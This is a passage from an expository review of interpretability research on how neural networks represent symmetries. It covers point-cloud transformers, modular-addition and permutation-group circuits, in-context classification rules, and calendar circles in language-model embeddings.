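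Santos-Escriche and colleagues examined the first block of a model trained on ModelNet10 with 16 shifted copies per object. In the attention maps of three test objects, all the weight fell on a single point, often the same one for different shifts of an object. For those objects, this rules out subtracting the mean, which requires equal attention to every point. It also rules out comparing each point with its neighbours, as a convolutional network would. Across the test set, the attention output had a negative cosine similarity with the residual vector it was added to, as a subtraction requires. But cosine similarity measures only direction, and a shift cancels only if the layer subtracts the right amount.

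The ablation supports the role of the residual connection. A model with attention, layer normalisation and residual connections but no MLPs became translation invariant and solved 3D Topology. Without the residual connections, it could not do both. The result was the same on 3D Tetris, a set of eight shapes of four points each. These experiments are as consistent with any weighted average as with a single landmark, so the evidence for a landmark comes from the attention maps.

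Language models also have attention sinks, tokens that attract a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. *What are you sinking?* (2025) interprets them as geometric reference points. Their resemblance to landmarks suggests a similar role, but a sink in a sentence need not help the model respect any symmetry.

### Scale: normalisation and a large attention output

Layer normalisation gives every token's vector the same mean and spread, which removes most of the effect of size. The vector (1, 3) has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so it becomes (−1, 1). Tripling it to (3, 9) also triples the mean and standard deviation, so the result is still (−1, 1). Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) derived this invariance to rescaling in *Layer Normalization*, which introduced the method, and noted that it does not extend to shifts of the data. For example, adding 5 to the first entry of (1, 3)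 gives (6, 3), which normalises to (1, −1).

In a model where every block is normalisation followed by attention, with no residual connections, the first normalisation therefore removes the object's size. Size can then affect the output only through the offset in the input projection, which doesn't grow with the object. When Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained such a model, it became scale invariant and solved both 3D Topology and 3D Tetris.

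Normalisation also matters inside attention. Each score is a product of two points, so without normalisation, doubling the object would quadruple every score and sharpen the attention. If the attention weights do stay fixed, scaling the object multiplies the logits of a purely linear stack of attention layers by the same factor. Doubling the object might then change the logits from (2, 0) to (4, 0), which keeps the predicted class invariant but raises its probability from 0.88 to 0.98.

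A full transformer's residual connections carry the unnormalised vector past the normalisation. When the object grows by a factor c, a block's attention step outputs cX + S, where X is the original residual vector and S is the attention output, which does not change. The larger S is relative to X, the less c matters. If X has length 1 and S has length 20, enlarging the object by half changes the sum by less than 3 per cent, and the next normalisation rescales the total anyway. In models trained with scaled copies, the attention output was larger than the residual, but only in the second block. No ablation has tested this part of the account.

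### Why combinations are harder

A function that is exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations is also invariant to both together, since f(t(Rx)) = f(Rx) = f(x). Combined groups must therefore be difficult because the network learns the invariances only approximately and from few examples. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that small errors compound when several transformations act at once, and that nearly every training copy mixes several transformations, so few examples show any one alone.

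They also suggest that the mechanisms place conflicting demands on the same components. Translation invariance relies on the residual connection, while scale invariance requires suppressing what the residual connection carries. A model could in principle achieve both, for example by subtracting a landmark in the first block and normalising the differences in the second. Training has to find an arrangement like this within two blocks, while also meeting the constraints that rotation invariance places on the scores.

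On 3D Tetris, models with two or four attention heads did only slightly better on combined groups. Extra heads might help if competition for components were the main obstacle, because each symmetry could have its own head, but the heads did not divide the symmetries this way. In an example with two heads trained on rotations with shifts, one head was more invariant than the other to both. The basic findings also held with several kinds of positional encoding based on the points' coordinates.

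### From invariant attention to equivariant outputs

Some outputs should move with the object. Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained the same kind of transformer on ShapeNet, a larger collection of point clouds, to predict the direction perpendicular to the surface at each point. This direction should rotate with the object. For shifts and scaling, the task was to predict the centre of the part each point belongs to. Task errors were low, and equivariance errors were mostly low too, including on transformations larger than those in training.

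Invariant attention weights are useful here because a weighted sum of vectors rotates correctly if its weights don't change. Let αᵢⱼ be the attention weights and W the value matrix. If W commutes with the rotation, so that WR = RW, then

Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W(Rxⱼ) = R Σⱼ αᵢⱼ Wxⱼ

Villar and colleagues prove that every vector function that is equivariant under rotations and reflections can be written as a sum of the input vectors, each multiplied by an invariant coefficient. For example, the electrostatic force on a charge is a sum of its displacements from the other charges, each with a weight that depends on distance. They also show that the coefficients can be chosen to sum to one if the output should shift with the object, and to zero if the output should stay the same when the object shifts. This connects the last two mechanisms. Attention weights sum to one, so a weighted average of points shifts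 with them. Subtracting that average from a point makes the coefficients sum to zero, so the result doesn't change when all the points shift together.

*SE(3)-Transformers* (Fuchs, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) builds the same division into an architecture. It restricts the query, key and value maps so that values rotate with the object and queries and keys rotate together, which makes the inner products of queries and keys invariant. The architecture uses only differences between positions, so shifts cancel without a landmark.

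In the trained ShapeNet model, the attention weights were approximately invariant under rotations and reflections, as the mechanism requires. The value matrix was not a multiple of the identity, so it did not commute with every rotation and reflection of the full token space. Santos-Escriche and colleagues therefore propose that the value map is equivariant only on the activations that real objects and their rotated copies produce. To test this, they computed the inner products between each test object's value vectors and found that rotating the object changed them little.

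Like the comparison of inner products by Schlesinger and colleagues, that test cannot distinguish value vectors that rotate from value vectors that stay fixed. Comparing the value matrix with the identity is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a value matrix can be exactly equivariant without being a multiple of the identity. Suppose a token holds two arrows, (u, v), and the matrix swaps them. Rotating both arrows and then swapping them gives the same result as swapping and then rotating. A 64-number token has room for many arrows, so the trained matrix might be closer to exact equivariance than the comparison with the identity suggests.

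Equivariance is also easier to lose than invariance. Once a network has reduced its input to invariant numbers, anything it computes from them alone is also invariant, whereas a vector stays equivariant only if every later layer preserves equivariance. Residual addition does, but an MLP generally does not. After the first block's MLP, the inner products varied more under rotation than the inner products of the value vectors, but still much less than in a baseline that matched each object with rotated copies of other objects.

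### Interventions that could test the mechanisms

Santos-Escriche and colleagues say that their work covers small transformers and point clouds, that the extension to equivariance is preliminary, and that they have not yet tested the causal role of the mechanisms with targeted interventions. Their ablations train new, smaller models, so the results show what those components can learn to do. A full model with MLPs might achieve the same invariance through a different mechanism.

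The derivations suggest interventions to try on a trained model without retraining it. If the first block removes a shift t by subtracting a landmark, then multiplying its attention output by 0.9 should leave about 0.1t of the shift in place, and the invariance error should grow with the size of the shift. Forcing the attention onto a different point of the object should preserve translation invariance, even if it changes the prediction. In a model trained on scaled copies, shrinking the second block's attention output should make the answers depend more on size.

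## Can a network's algorithm be recovered from the symmetry of its task?

For the point-cloud transformers, the symmetry of the task suggested which computations to look for but left much of the algorithm undetermined. Researchers have recovered more of the algorithm in small networks trained on the operations of finite groups. In these tasks, the symmetry determines the right answer for every input, and there are few enough inputs to check them all.

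### Modular addition as rotation

Modular addition is addition on a clock face with p hours, numbered from 0 to p − 1. With p = 7, for example, 3 + 5 = 8 wraps around to 1. Raising either input by one raises the answer by one, and this symmetry, together with 0 + 0 = 0, determines the whole addition table.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on this task with p = 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted the training pairs, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could also answer the others. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. From the weights and activations, they worked out how the finished network adds:

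1. For a few frequencies k, turn each input into a point on a circle, (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p.
2. Combine the two points with the identity cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb, and its counterpart for the sine.
3. For each candidate answer c, compute cos w(a + b − c) and add the results over the frequencies. This sum is the logit for c.

For p = 7, a = 3 and b = 5, the cosines are:

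```
c          0      1      2      3      4      5      6
k = 1    0.62   1.00   0.62  −0.22  −0.90  −0.90  −0.22
k = 2   −0.22   1.00  −0.22  −0.90   0.62   0.62  −0.90
k = 3   −0.90   1.00  −0.90   0.62  −0.22  −0.22   0.62
sum     −0.50   3.00  −0.50  −0.50  −0.50  −0.50  −0.50
```

At c = 1, the angle is a whole number of turns for every k, so all three cosines equal 1. At every other value of c, they partly cancel. A single frequency would be enough to rank the right answer first, but with p = 113 its lead over the neighbouring answers would be only 0.0015. The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies.

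The frequencies are irreducible components. Raising a by one rotates the point at frequency k by the angle w and never mixes it with the points at other frequencies, much as a quarter turn rotates the pair (p − r, q − s) in the four-pixel image. Someone who knew only the symmetry of the task could therefore have guessed the right coordinates for reading the weights, though not which five frequencies training would pick. (Language models also place the months on a circle.)

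A weighted sum of the five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variance in the network's logits. The ablations are stronger evidence. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits increased the loss significantly, while removing everything except the five reduced it by 70 per cent. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the ten directions in the MLP's activations that carry the sines and cosines, the loss halved. Removing those ten directions instead raised the loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 of uniform guessing. *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) derives a similar solution analytically for a simpler network, with waves that reinforce one another at the right answer.

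Knowing the algorithm also let Nanda and colleagues track how it formed. They measured the loss at earlier stages of training with only the five frequencies, and again without them. The circular algorithm had formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data. Test accuracy jumped suddenly afterwards, as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers. However, these measurements require the finished network's frequencies, so they explain the jump in hindsight but can't be used to predict when one will happen.

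The same symmetry permits other algorithms. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) recounts that Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm described above the "clock", found networks that used an alternative they called the "pizza", and showed that a network can run several algorithms in parallel. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) also reports the pizza algorithm, which adds the two points on the circle instead of multiplying cosines. Their sum points in the right direction, but it is short when the points lie on opposite sides. In the version described in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024), this shortening multiplies each final cosine by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|. In the example above, the factors are 0.62, 0.22 and 0.90. The right answer's total falls from 3 to 1.75, still well above the best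 wrong answer's total of 0.22.

These factors break the exact symmetry of the logits. Raising a by one and lowering b by one leaves the clock's logits unchanged but changes the pizza's, so one can tell the two apart by comparing their logits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues, as its title indicates, for a single algorithm at a more abstract level.

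### Matrices or cosets?

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the clock algorithm to other groups. Their main network has one hidden layer and composes the 120 permutations of five objects. Given permutations x and y, it predicts xy, which means "apply y, then x", and the order matters.

They proposed that the network stores an action matrix ρ(x) for each permutation, multiplies ρ(x)ρ(y) to get ρ(xy), and gives each candidate answer z the logit

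tr ρ(xyz⁻¹)

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the identity matrix, which appears when z = xy. In modular addition, ρ is a rotation of the plane, and its trace is 2 cos w(a + b − c), so the clock is a special case. Two irreducible components explained 84.8 per cent of the variance in the logits, and discarding the rest reduced the test loss by 70 per cent. Which components a network learned varied from one training run to another.

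In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and described a different algorithm, which relies on cosets. The six permutations of three positions give a simple example. The only two that leave position 3 in place are the one that does nothing and the one that swaps 1 and 2. They form a subgroup, a group inside the larger group. Combining each of them with the same fixed permutation gives a coset. If the fixed permutation acts last, the result is a left coset, such as the two permutations that send 3 to 1. If it acts first, the result is a right coset, such as the two that send 1 to 3.

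Suppose a neuron should detect whether xy sends 1 to 3. If y sends 1 to position j, then xy sends 1 to 3 exactly when x sends j to 3. Give positions 1, 2 and 3 the values 1, 0 and −1. The neuron takes the value of the position that x sends to 3 and subtracts the value of the position to which y sends 1. The difference is zero exactly when the two positions match. If it is positive, the ReLU passes it on, and the neuron lowers the logits of all answers that send 1 to 3. The term that depends on x is constant on right cosets of the subgroup that fixes 3, and the term that depends on y is constant on left cosets of the subgroup that fixes 1. For five objects, knowing whether a permutation sends i to j for each of the 25 pairs (i, j) is enough to identify it.

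Stander and colleagues trained 228 networks on permutations of five or six objects and found that the vast majority of neurons were almost perfectly constant on the cosets of some subgroup. They saw no sign of matrix multiplication, except in the one-number component that records whether a permutation is even or odd.

The logits can't settle this dispute. The trace of a permutation matrix counts the positions that the permutation leaves in place, so tr ρ(xyz⁻¹) counts the positions where xy and z agree. A network that counted shared cosets would arrive at the same number. (The irreducible component has a trace one lower, which makes no difference to the ranking.)

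Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the networks. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution to every neuron reduced accuracy to zero, but flipping the signs of both inputs' contributions did no harm. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value kept accuracy at 100 per cent and lowered the loss. They argued that the coset explanation predicts this result, because under it only the difference between zero and non-zero matters, and that the matrix multiplication explanation does not.

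### One circuit with both properties

Wu and colleagues found that both descriptions of the neurons were right, but that neither captured how the neurons work together. They explain this with a finite set of vectors that the action matrices permute, which they call a ρ-set. For three objects, the action matrices rotate and reflect the plane, and the corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set. For five objects, the simplest ρ-set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions.

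Each neuron corresponds to a pair of these vectors, b and b′, and all the neurons in a circuit share one further vector, a. Adding them up gives the logit

f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(z)b′ · ReLU[bᵀρ(x)a − aᵀρ(y)b′]

where the sum runs over all pairs. A neuron depends on x only through where x⁻¹ sends b, which makes it constant on cosets. It is also a linear function of the entries of ρ(x), as the matrix account requires. Since the group only permutes the vectors, we can relabel the terms of the sum and get

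f(z | x, y) = −Σ bᵀρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹)b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

The inputs and the candidate answer z now enter only through x⁻¹zy⁻¹, which is the identity when z = xy. For a triangle with corners at distance 1 from the centre, and a vector a whose inner products with the corners are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer gets a logit of 2 and the five wrong ones get 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1. These six values are the same for all 36 pairs of inputs. The neuron in the coset example is one of the nine in this circuit.

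The circuit also explains the odd result with the absolute value. ReLU(t) equals (t + |t|)/2, and the t terms cancel in the sum because the vectors of the ρ-set add up to zero. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value therefore doubles the circuit's logits, which lowers the loss of a network that already gives correct answers. Flipping both signs changes nothing, again because the t terms cancel. These interventions are therefore weak evidence for the coset algorithm. Wu and colleagues also got similar results from them on a network that the coset account could not describe.

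Their account also explains why, in the earlier data, networks learned one of the five-object group's two four-dimensional irreducible components far more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has five vectors for the common component and ten for the rare one, so a full circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Proofs as a test of explanations

Three groups of researchers had explained much the same networks in three different ways, each with supporting evidence. Wu and colleagues proposed a stricter test, in which a good explanation should make it less work to prove the network's accuracy than to try every input.

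Their program takes the weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a lower bound on accuracy that holds even if the explanation is wrong. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and computes the margin between the correct answer's logit and the next highest. It then bounds how far the real network's logits can differ from the ideal ones. Wherever the margin exceeds this bound, the real network must be right. Under the ρ-set explanation, the idealised network has the same margin for every input, so checking one input is enough. The total work grows with the square of the group's size, while the work of trying every input grows with the cube.

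The program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 of 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds to check all 14,400 inputs. The coset explanation gave a lower bound of zero on accuracy for every network.

The ρ-set explanation also gave a bound of zero for roughly half of the networks, although all of them were about 100 per cent accurate. Many of the networks with a zero bound deviated visibly from the circuit. In some, the vector a varied between neurons, and these networks also had higher losses and larger weights. In others, some of the pairs (b, b′) were missing. The average bound was 91.7 per cent among the 55 networks with neither defect. All 100 networks had the matrix and coset properties that the earlier papers reported, so checking for those properties could not have revealed that half the networks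 worked differently.

A bound of zero is much easier to dismiss than a high one. It doesn't refute an explanation, because the step from an informal account to a proof may be too pessimistic. This is a fair defence of the coset account, which correctly describes individual neurons but doesn't specify how strongly each one should respond.

### Reading an update rule from a symmetrised transformer

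This work, from 2023 and 2024, used networks with a single layer and a finite list of inputs. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (Lutz, Haris and colleagues, 2026) studies a deeper transformer with continuous inputs, whose task is in-context classification. Each prompt contains 64 points, each labelled with one of three classes, and an unlabelled test point. The classes depend on hidden directions that change with every prompt, so the model has to work out the rule from the examples.

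Reordering the examples or the seven feature coordinates should not affect the answer, and renaming the classes should rename the answer in the same way. Attention makes the answer independent of the order of the examples. Ordinary training does not enforce the other two symmetries, and the trained weights show little visible structure.

Lutz and colleagues therefore trained a second model under a constraint. They randomly shuffled the feature coordinates and the class coordinates before each attention layer and undid the shuffle after it. The weights could compensate for a fixed shuffle, but not for one that changes on every pass, so each layer had to learn a computation that works for any order of the coordinates.

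Each layer has two 10 × 10 matrices that matter, one for the attention scores and one for the values. Commuting with every shuffle leaves six free numbers in each. Training brought three of these close to zero and tied a fourth to one of the others, which leaves two. With the feature vectors as the rows of X and the label vectors as the rows of Y, a layer then computes

A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ)
X ← X + α′AX
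Y ← Y + γ′AY

Here, A and the updates use labels with their average over the classes subtracted. Only the given examples receive attention, and the four coefficients can differ between layers. Each point moves towards a weighted average of the examples that resemble it in features and label, and the same weights are used to update its label vector.

For example, suppose one example of class 1 is at position 1 on a line and one of class 2 is at −1, with the test point at 0.5 and all coefficients equal to 1. The test point's label vector starts at zero, so its attention weights, 0.73 and 0.27, depend only on the features. After one layer the test point has moved to 0.96, and its label vector is (0.23, −0.23), which favours class 1. The next layer starts from these values, which place the test point more clearly in class 1. This rule moves the data themselves, whereas many researchers had supposed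 that transformers solve such tasks by something like gradient descent, which would adjust a classifier while the data stay fixed.

Under this rule, unlabelled points should help because they also show where the clusters lie. Lutz and colleagues trained a transformer on prompts with eight labelled points and up to 120 unlabelled ones. Accuracy rose from about 75 to over 80 per cent as they added unlabelled points, and the advantage over a standard classifier disappeared when they replaced these points with random noise. Symmetrised models had the same pattern of weights when trained on this task, on data with 30 per cent of the labels wrong, and on classes defined by the nearest of several centres.

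### Does the rule describe the ordinary model?

Lutz and colleagues say that the constraint leaves the learned algorithm essentially unchanged and only removes arbitrary choices of coordinates. Averaged over five training runs, the constrained and ordinary models gave nearly the same probabilities to the right class (R² above 0.98). Their answers also responded similarly to small changes in the test point (rank correlation above 0.95) and in the examples (about 0.8). Two ordinary models from different training runs agreed with each other no more closely. The rule with two numbers per matrix matched the ordinary model's outputs with an R² of about 0.9.

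This is good evidence that the two models compute nearly the same function, but weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way, because the comparisons measure only outputs and how outputs respond to inputs. The two pixel-sum networks would score perfectly on all of them despite having different hidden layers. The symmetrised model was also trained separately, so its tidy weights are not the ordinary model's weights expressed in better coordinates.

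Arbitrary coordinates probably don't account for all of the disorder in the ordinary model. The matrices that Lutz and colleagues compared are products that attention's parameter symmetry leaves unchanged, so that symmetry can't be the cause. The residual connections also carry the original features and labels forward in fixed coordinates. The ordinary model may therefore compute something slightly different at each layer, with the layers together producing almost the same answer.

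One could test this on the ordinary model's activations. If the model follows the rule, its activations after the second layer should match the rule's X and Y at that point, perhaps after a linear change of coordinates that is the same for every prompt. Replacing the activations with the rule's values, converted to those coordinates, should then barely change the final answer. Even a positive result would apply only to attention layers without MLPs or normalisation, on synthetic tasks whose symmetries are known exactly. The method would also miss any algorithm that must treat some coordinates differently from others, because the shuffling prevents the model from learning one.

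## Why do language models place the months on a circle?

The small networks in the previous section learned circles from tasks that were cyclic by design. Language models learn to predict text, very little of which is calendar arithmetic, yet their activations for the twelve months also lie in calendar order around a loop. Activations for years lie along a rippled open curve, and a linear map can recover a city's latitude and longitude from the activations for its name.

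*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces all three patterns to an approximate symmetry of the training text. How often two months appear near each other depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February appear together about as often as November and December. Shifting every month forward by one leaves the table of these frequencies almost unchanged. The same is true of years and the interval between them, and of places and the distance between them.

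### From word counts to a circle

The theory is about word embedding models such as word2vec, which give each word one fixed vector and learn only from which words occur near each other. Let Pᵢ be the frequency of word i, and Pᵢⱼ the frequency with which words i and j occur close together. The matrix M compares this with chance:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry is zero if the two words meet as often as chance predicts, and positive if they meet more often. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that the embeddings approximately encode the leading eigenvectors of M, each scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue. (An eigenvector is a pattern of numbers over the words that M only rescales, and the eigenvalue is the scale factor.) If M has no negative eigenvalues and the embeddings have enough dimensions, the inner products between the month vectors reproduce the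 months' own 12 × 12 block of M. We can then work with that block alone:

1. Assume that the entry for two months depends only on the number of months d between them, and call it c_d.
2. Each row of the block is then the row above it, shifted by one place. A matrix like this is circulant.
3. Multiply it by the wave vⱼ = cos(2πkj/12). The months d places before and after j have the same coefficient, and cos(A + B) + cos(A − B) = 2 cos A cos B. The result is therefore the same wave, multiplied by λₖ = c₀ + 2c₁cos(2πk/12) + … + 2c₅cos(10πk/12) + c₆cos(πk).
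4. For k from 1 to 5, the sine wave has the same eigenvalue as the cosine wave. Together they give month j the coordinates √λₖ (cos(2πkj/12), sin(2πkj/12)), up to a common factor, which is a point on a circle.
5. If co-occurrence falls off smoothly with distance, λₖ is largest for the slowest wave, k = 1. The most prominent plane therefore shows the months going round once per year.

The four seasons make a smaller example. Suppose the entries of M are 1 for a season with itself, 0.4 for neighbours and 0.1 for opposites:

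```
          spring  summer  autumn  winter
spring     1.0     0.4     0.1     0.4
summer     0.4     1.0     0.4     0.1
autumn     0.1     0.4     1.0     0.4
winter     0.4     0.1     0.4     1.0
```

The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1) both have eigenvalue 0.9, and the alternating pattern (1, −1, 1, −1) has eigenvalue 0.3. These are the irreducible components of the four-pixel image again. Once we subtract the average vector, which removes the constant pattern, the embeddings are:

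```
spring   ( 0.67,  0,     0.27)
summer   ( 0,     0.67, −0.27)
autumn   (−0.67,  0,     0.27)
winter   ( 0,    −0.67, −0.27)
```

The first two coordinates put the seasons in order around a square. The third rises and falls twice around the square, bending it into a saddle. The months form the same saddle shape in three dimensions.

### The size of each wave

In Wikipedia, the entries of M for pairs of months fall off roughly exponentially with the interval between them. Let the year have length 2, and let σ be the distance over which the association fades. For many evenly spaced words, the wave with n cycles per year then has amplitude

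aₙ = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

With σ = 1 (half a year), a₁ = √(2/10.87) ≈ 0.43 and a₂ = √(2/40.48) ≈ 0.22. The exact formula for twelve words gives 0.43 and 0.23. The yearly circle is about twice as wide as the next one and accounts for roughly 60 per cent of the variance among the months. If the association faded much faster, with σ = 0.1, the amplitudes would be 0.43 and 0.38, and the yearly circle would stand out much less.

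Years do not wrap around, so 1700 and 2020 are not neighbours and the matrix is no longer circulant. With the same exponential decay, its eigenvectors are still sines and cosines (with a constant subtracted from the cosines), but they no longer come in pairs with equal eigenvalues or complete a whole number of cycles. For σ = 1, the first three waves complete about 0.65, 1.05 and 1.56 cycles between the first year and the last. The first mostly rises and the second rises and falls, so plotting one against the other gives an arch. The faster, smaller waves add the ripples.

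This also explains why a linear map can recover a date or a position. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave improves the resolution. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for evenly spaced words, the relative squared error of the best linear map using r components falls at least as fast as 1/r for a single coordinate such as time, and at least as fast as 1/√r for position in two dimensions.

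### How well the predictions match

The predicted curves closely resemble those of embeddings trained on 2.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia. When Karkada and colleagues treated phrases such as "January 1" as single words, all 365 dates also fell along the predicted curves. The curve for years has kinks at the two world wars. Wikipedia has so many articles about the wars that those years are not interchangeable with others, so the kinks are expected if the symmetry causes the curve. May sits off the circle because the word is also a verb.

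The theory gets the frequencies and relative amplitudes roughly right, but usually not the absolute amplitudes. One reason is that the real M has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whereas the simple derivation assumes no negative ones. The exponential curve also fits poorly when a month is paired with itself. That misfit adds the same amount to every eigenvalue, which changes the relative sizes of the waves but not their shapes.

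A full language model changes each word's vector according to context, and the proof doesn't cover this. For full models, the evidence is a visual match between the predicted curves and activations from Gemma 2 2B, a language model with two billion weights. Context helps with May, whose activation moves onto the circle in later layers when the prompt makes clear that it is a month. But the way Gemma splits text into tokens makes the activations messier. It splits years into digits, so 1735 and 1835 have similar activations, and for US states the largest component separated one-token names from two-token names. Karkada and colleagues left that component out of the comparison.

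Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the match for months in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, using a much smaller sample of Wikipedia. The average co-occurrence at each interval explained 87 per cent of the variance across individual pairs of months. The predicted and actual embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

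They also extended the theory to other groups. If the co-occurrence table is symmetric under a group, the embeddings consist of matrix entries from the irreducible components of the group's action. In Bach's chorales, the 24 major and minor chords have nearly the same statistics after transposition or inversion, and the theory predicts their embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98. For ChordBERT, a transformer trained on chords, the cosine similarity is 0.91, but Storan and colleagues took the input for that prediction from the model's own activations, so the result tests whether the activations are symmetric, not whether the symmetry came from the training text.

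### Removing the months' co-occurrences

The circle can survive without data on how often months occur together. Karkada and colleagues describe their test as removing every sentence that contains two months, but in practice they edited the co-occurrence table. They set each pair of months to the frequency that chance predicts, which made the months' block of M zero. Embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still put the months on a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the deleted entries.

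The missing information comes from other words. "Ski" occurs more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. To model this, suppose that each seasonal word becomes 80 per cent more common than average at its peak time of year and 80 per cent rarer half a year later, following a cosine. If words occur independently once the time of year is given, averaging over the year gives

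Pᵢⱼ = PᵢPⱼ (1 + 0.32 cos(tᵢ − tⱼ))

where tᵢ is the time of year at which word i peaks, expressed as an angle. The time of year is a latent variable, one that never appears in the table but shapes many of its entries. With 1,200 such words, including the months, each month's position on the circle depends on a sum of 1,200 terms. Deleting the months' block removes twelve of them and shrinks the month's coordinates by about 1 per cent.

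This explanation depends on the embeddings having a limited number of dimensions. If they could reproduce every entry of M, they would also reproduce the block of zeros, and the circle would vanish. With 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words, they keep only the strongest patterns, and the seasonal pattern fills in that block.

As few as ten strongly seasonal words were enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues chose the seasonal words by comparing their embeddings with those of the months in calendar order, so this test shows that the information is present, but not that someone could find it without knowing the calendar. Editing the co-occurrence table is a milder change than deleting sentences, which would also remove some of the months' co-occurrences with seasonal words.

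### Does the model compute with the circle?

The theory explains why the circle exists, but testing whether a model uses it requires changing the activations. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". At the token for the day, they located the plane containing the circle, moved the activation to the point for another day, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation, so these models use the circle to answer. GPT-2 also has the circles, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as guessing would.

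*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that, to get the month six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. This differs from the method of small networks trained on modular addition, which add by rotating around a circle.

The strongest evidence comes from taking the part of the activation that carries the result and copying it between prompts. Copying it from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer "February". Copying it from "six months after August" into an addition problem tended to produce 14. The copied activations gave different numbers for sums of 3 and 15, which a rotation around a twelve-month circle could not distinguish because both mean March. Even when the model named the wrong month, as it did for questions like "twenty months after October", the copied activation produced the correct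 sum 63 per cent of the time.

The sum forms at the last token in layer 18, but Feucht and colleagues could not reliably find the calendar circle at that token until layers 22 to 25. They did find circles in layer 18, with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit ordinary decimal addition. The addition depends mostly on 28 neurons in that layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent.

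The two studies are compatible if the circle identifies the month in the question and a general adding mechanism does the arithmetic. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (2026) reports that the encoding of an interval transfers from hours to months, which also suggests a shared mechanism. The model's mistakes fit this account too, because for offsets of up to a year, most occur when the answer passes December, which is not a special point on a circle. Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one model, so the mechanism may differ in other models or for questions that require counting backwards.

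### Points between the days

A circle also contains points between neighbouring days, which may or may not represent anything in the model. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a smooth curve through Llama 3.1 8B's activations for the seven days. When they moved an activation along the curve, the output passed smoothly through the days in order, but moving it in a straight line made the output jump between non-neighbouring days.

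Those changes were in layer 28, close to the output. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, made similar changes in layer 2 and found that the later activations and the output changed in steps, barely moving near each day and moving quickly between days. Engels and colleagues had reported that "very early on Monday" moves the activation towards Sunday, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same kind of shift for clock times, but it was at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the activation halfway to the next day had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted. The co-occurrence theory is consistent with this, because it covers only the positions of the words, not the space between them.

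### Training the geometry directly

Knowing the geometry can still help improve a model. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports training a model's activations towards an idealised version of the Fourier features that Feucht and colleagues found, without training on the answers. On month arithmetic, this worked about as well as standard fine-tuning on the answers with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weights. Inserting the ideal geometry into the activations without training worked less well, so some of the improvement must come from changes that training makes elsewhere in the network.

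## What do symmetries demand of interpretability methods?

The researchers who found clocks, cosets and calendars knew roughly which structure to look for. Many interpretability methods don't need such a guess. Some search a network's activations for features, and others mark the parts of an input that influenced an answer. But these methods also rely on assumptions, some of which fail when inputs can be rotated or shifted.

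### One detector in many orientations

Ordinary convolutional networks have equivariance to shifts built in, but they learn something close to equivariance to rotations. As Gorton (2024) recounts in *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry*, Lenc and Vedaldi found evidence of this in 2015 by studying linear maps between a network's activations for an image and for its transformed copy. In 2020, Cammarata and colleagues described a family of curve-detecting neurons, each tuned to a different orientation. As a curve turns, one neuron's activation falls and another's rises. Olah and colleagues documented many such families in the same year, along with equivariant circuits connecting them.

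Suppose a layer has four units that respond to a curve at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, respectively. An upright curve gives the activations (1, 0, 0, 0), and rotating the curve by 90 degrees changes them to (0, 1, 0, 0).

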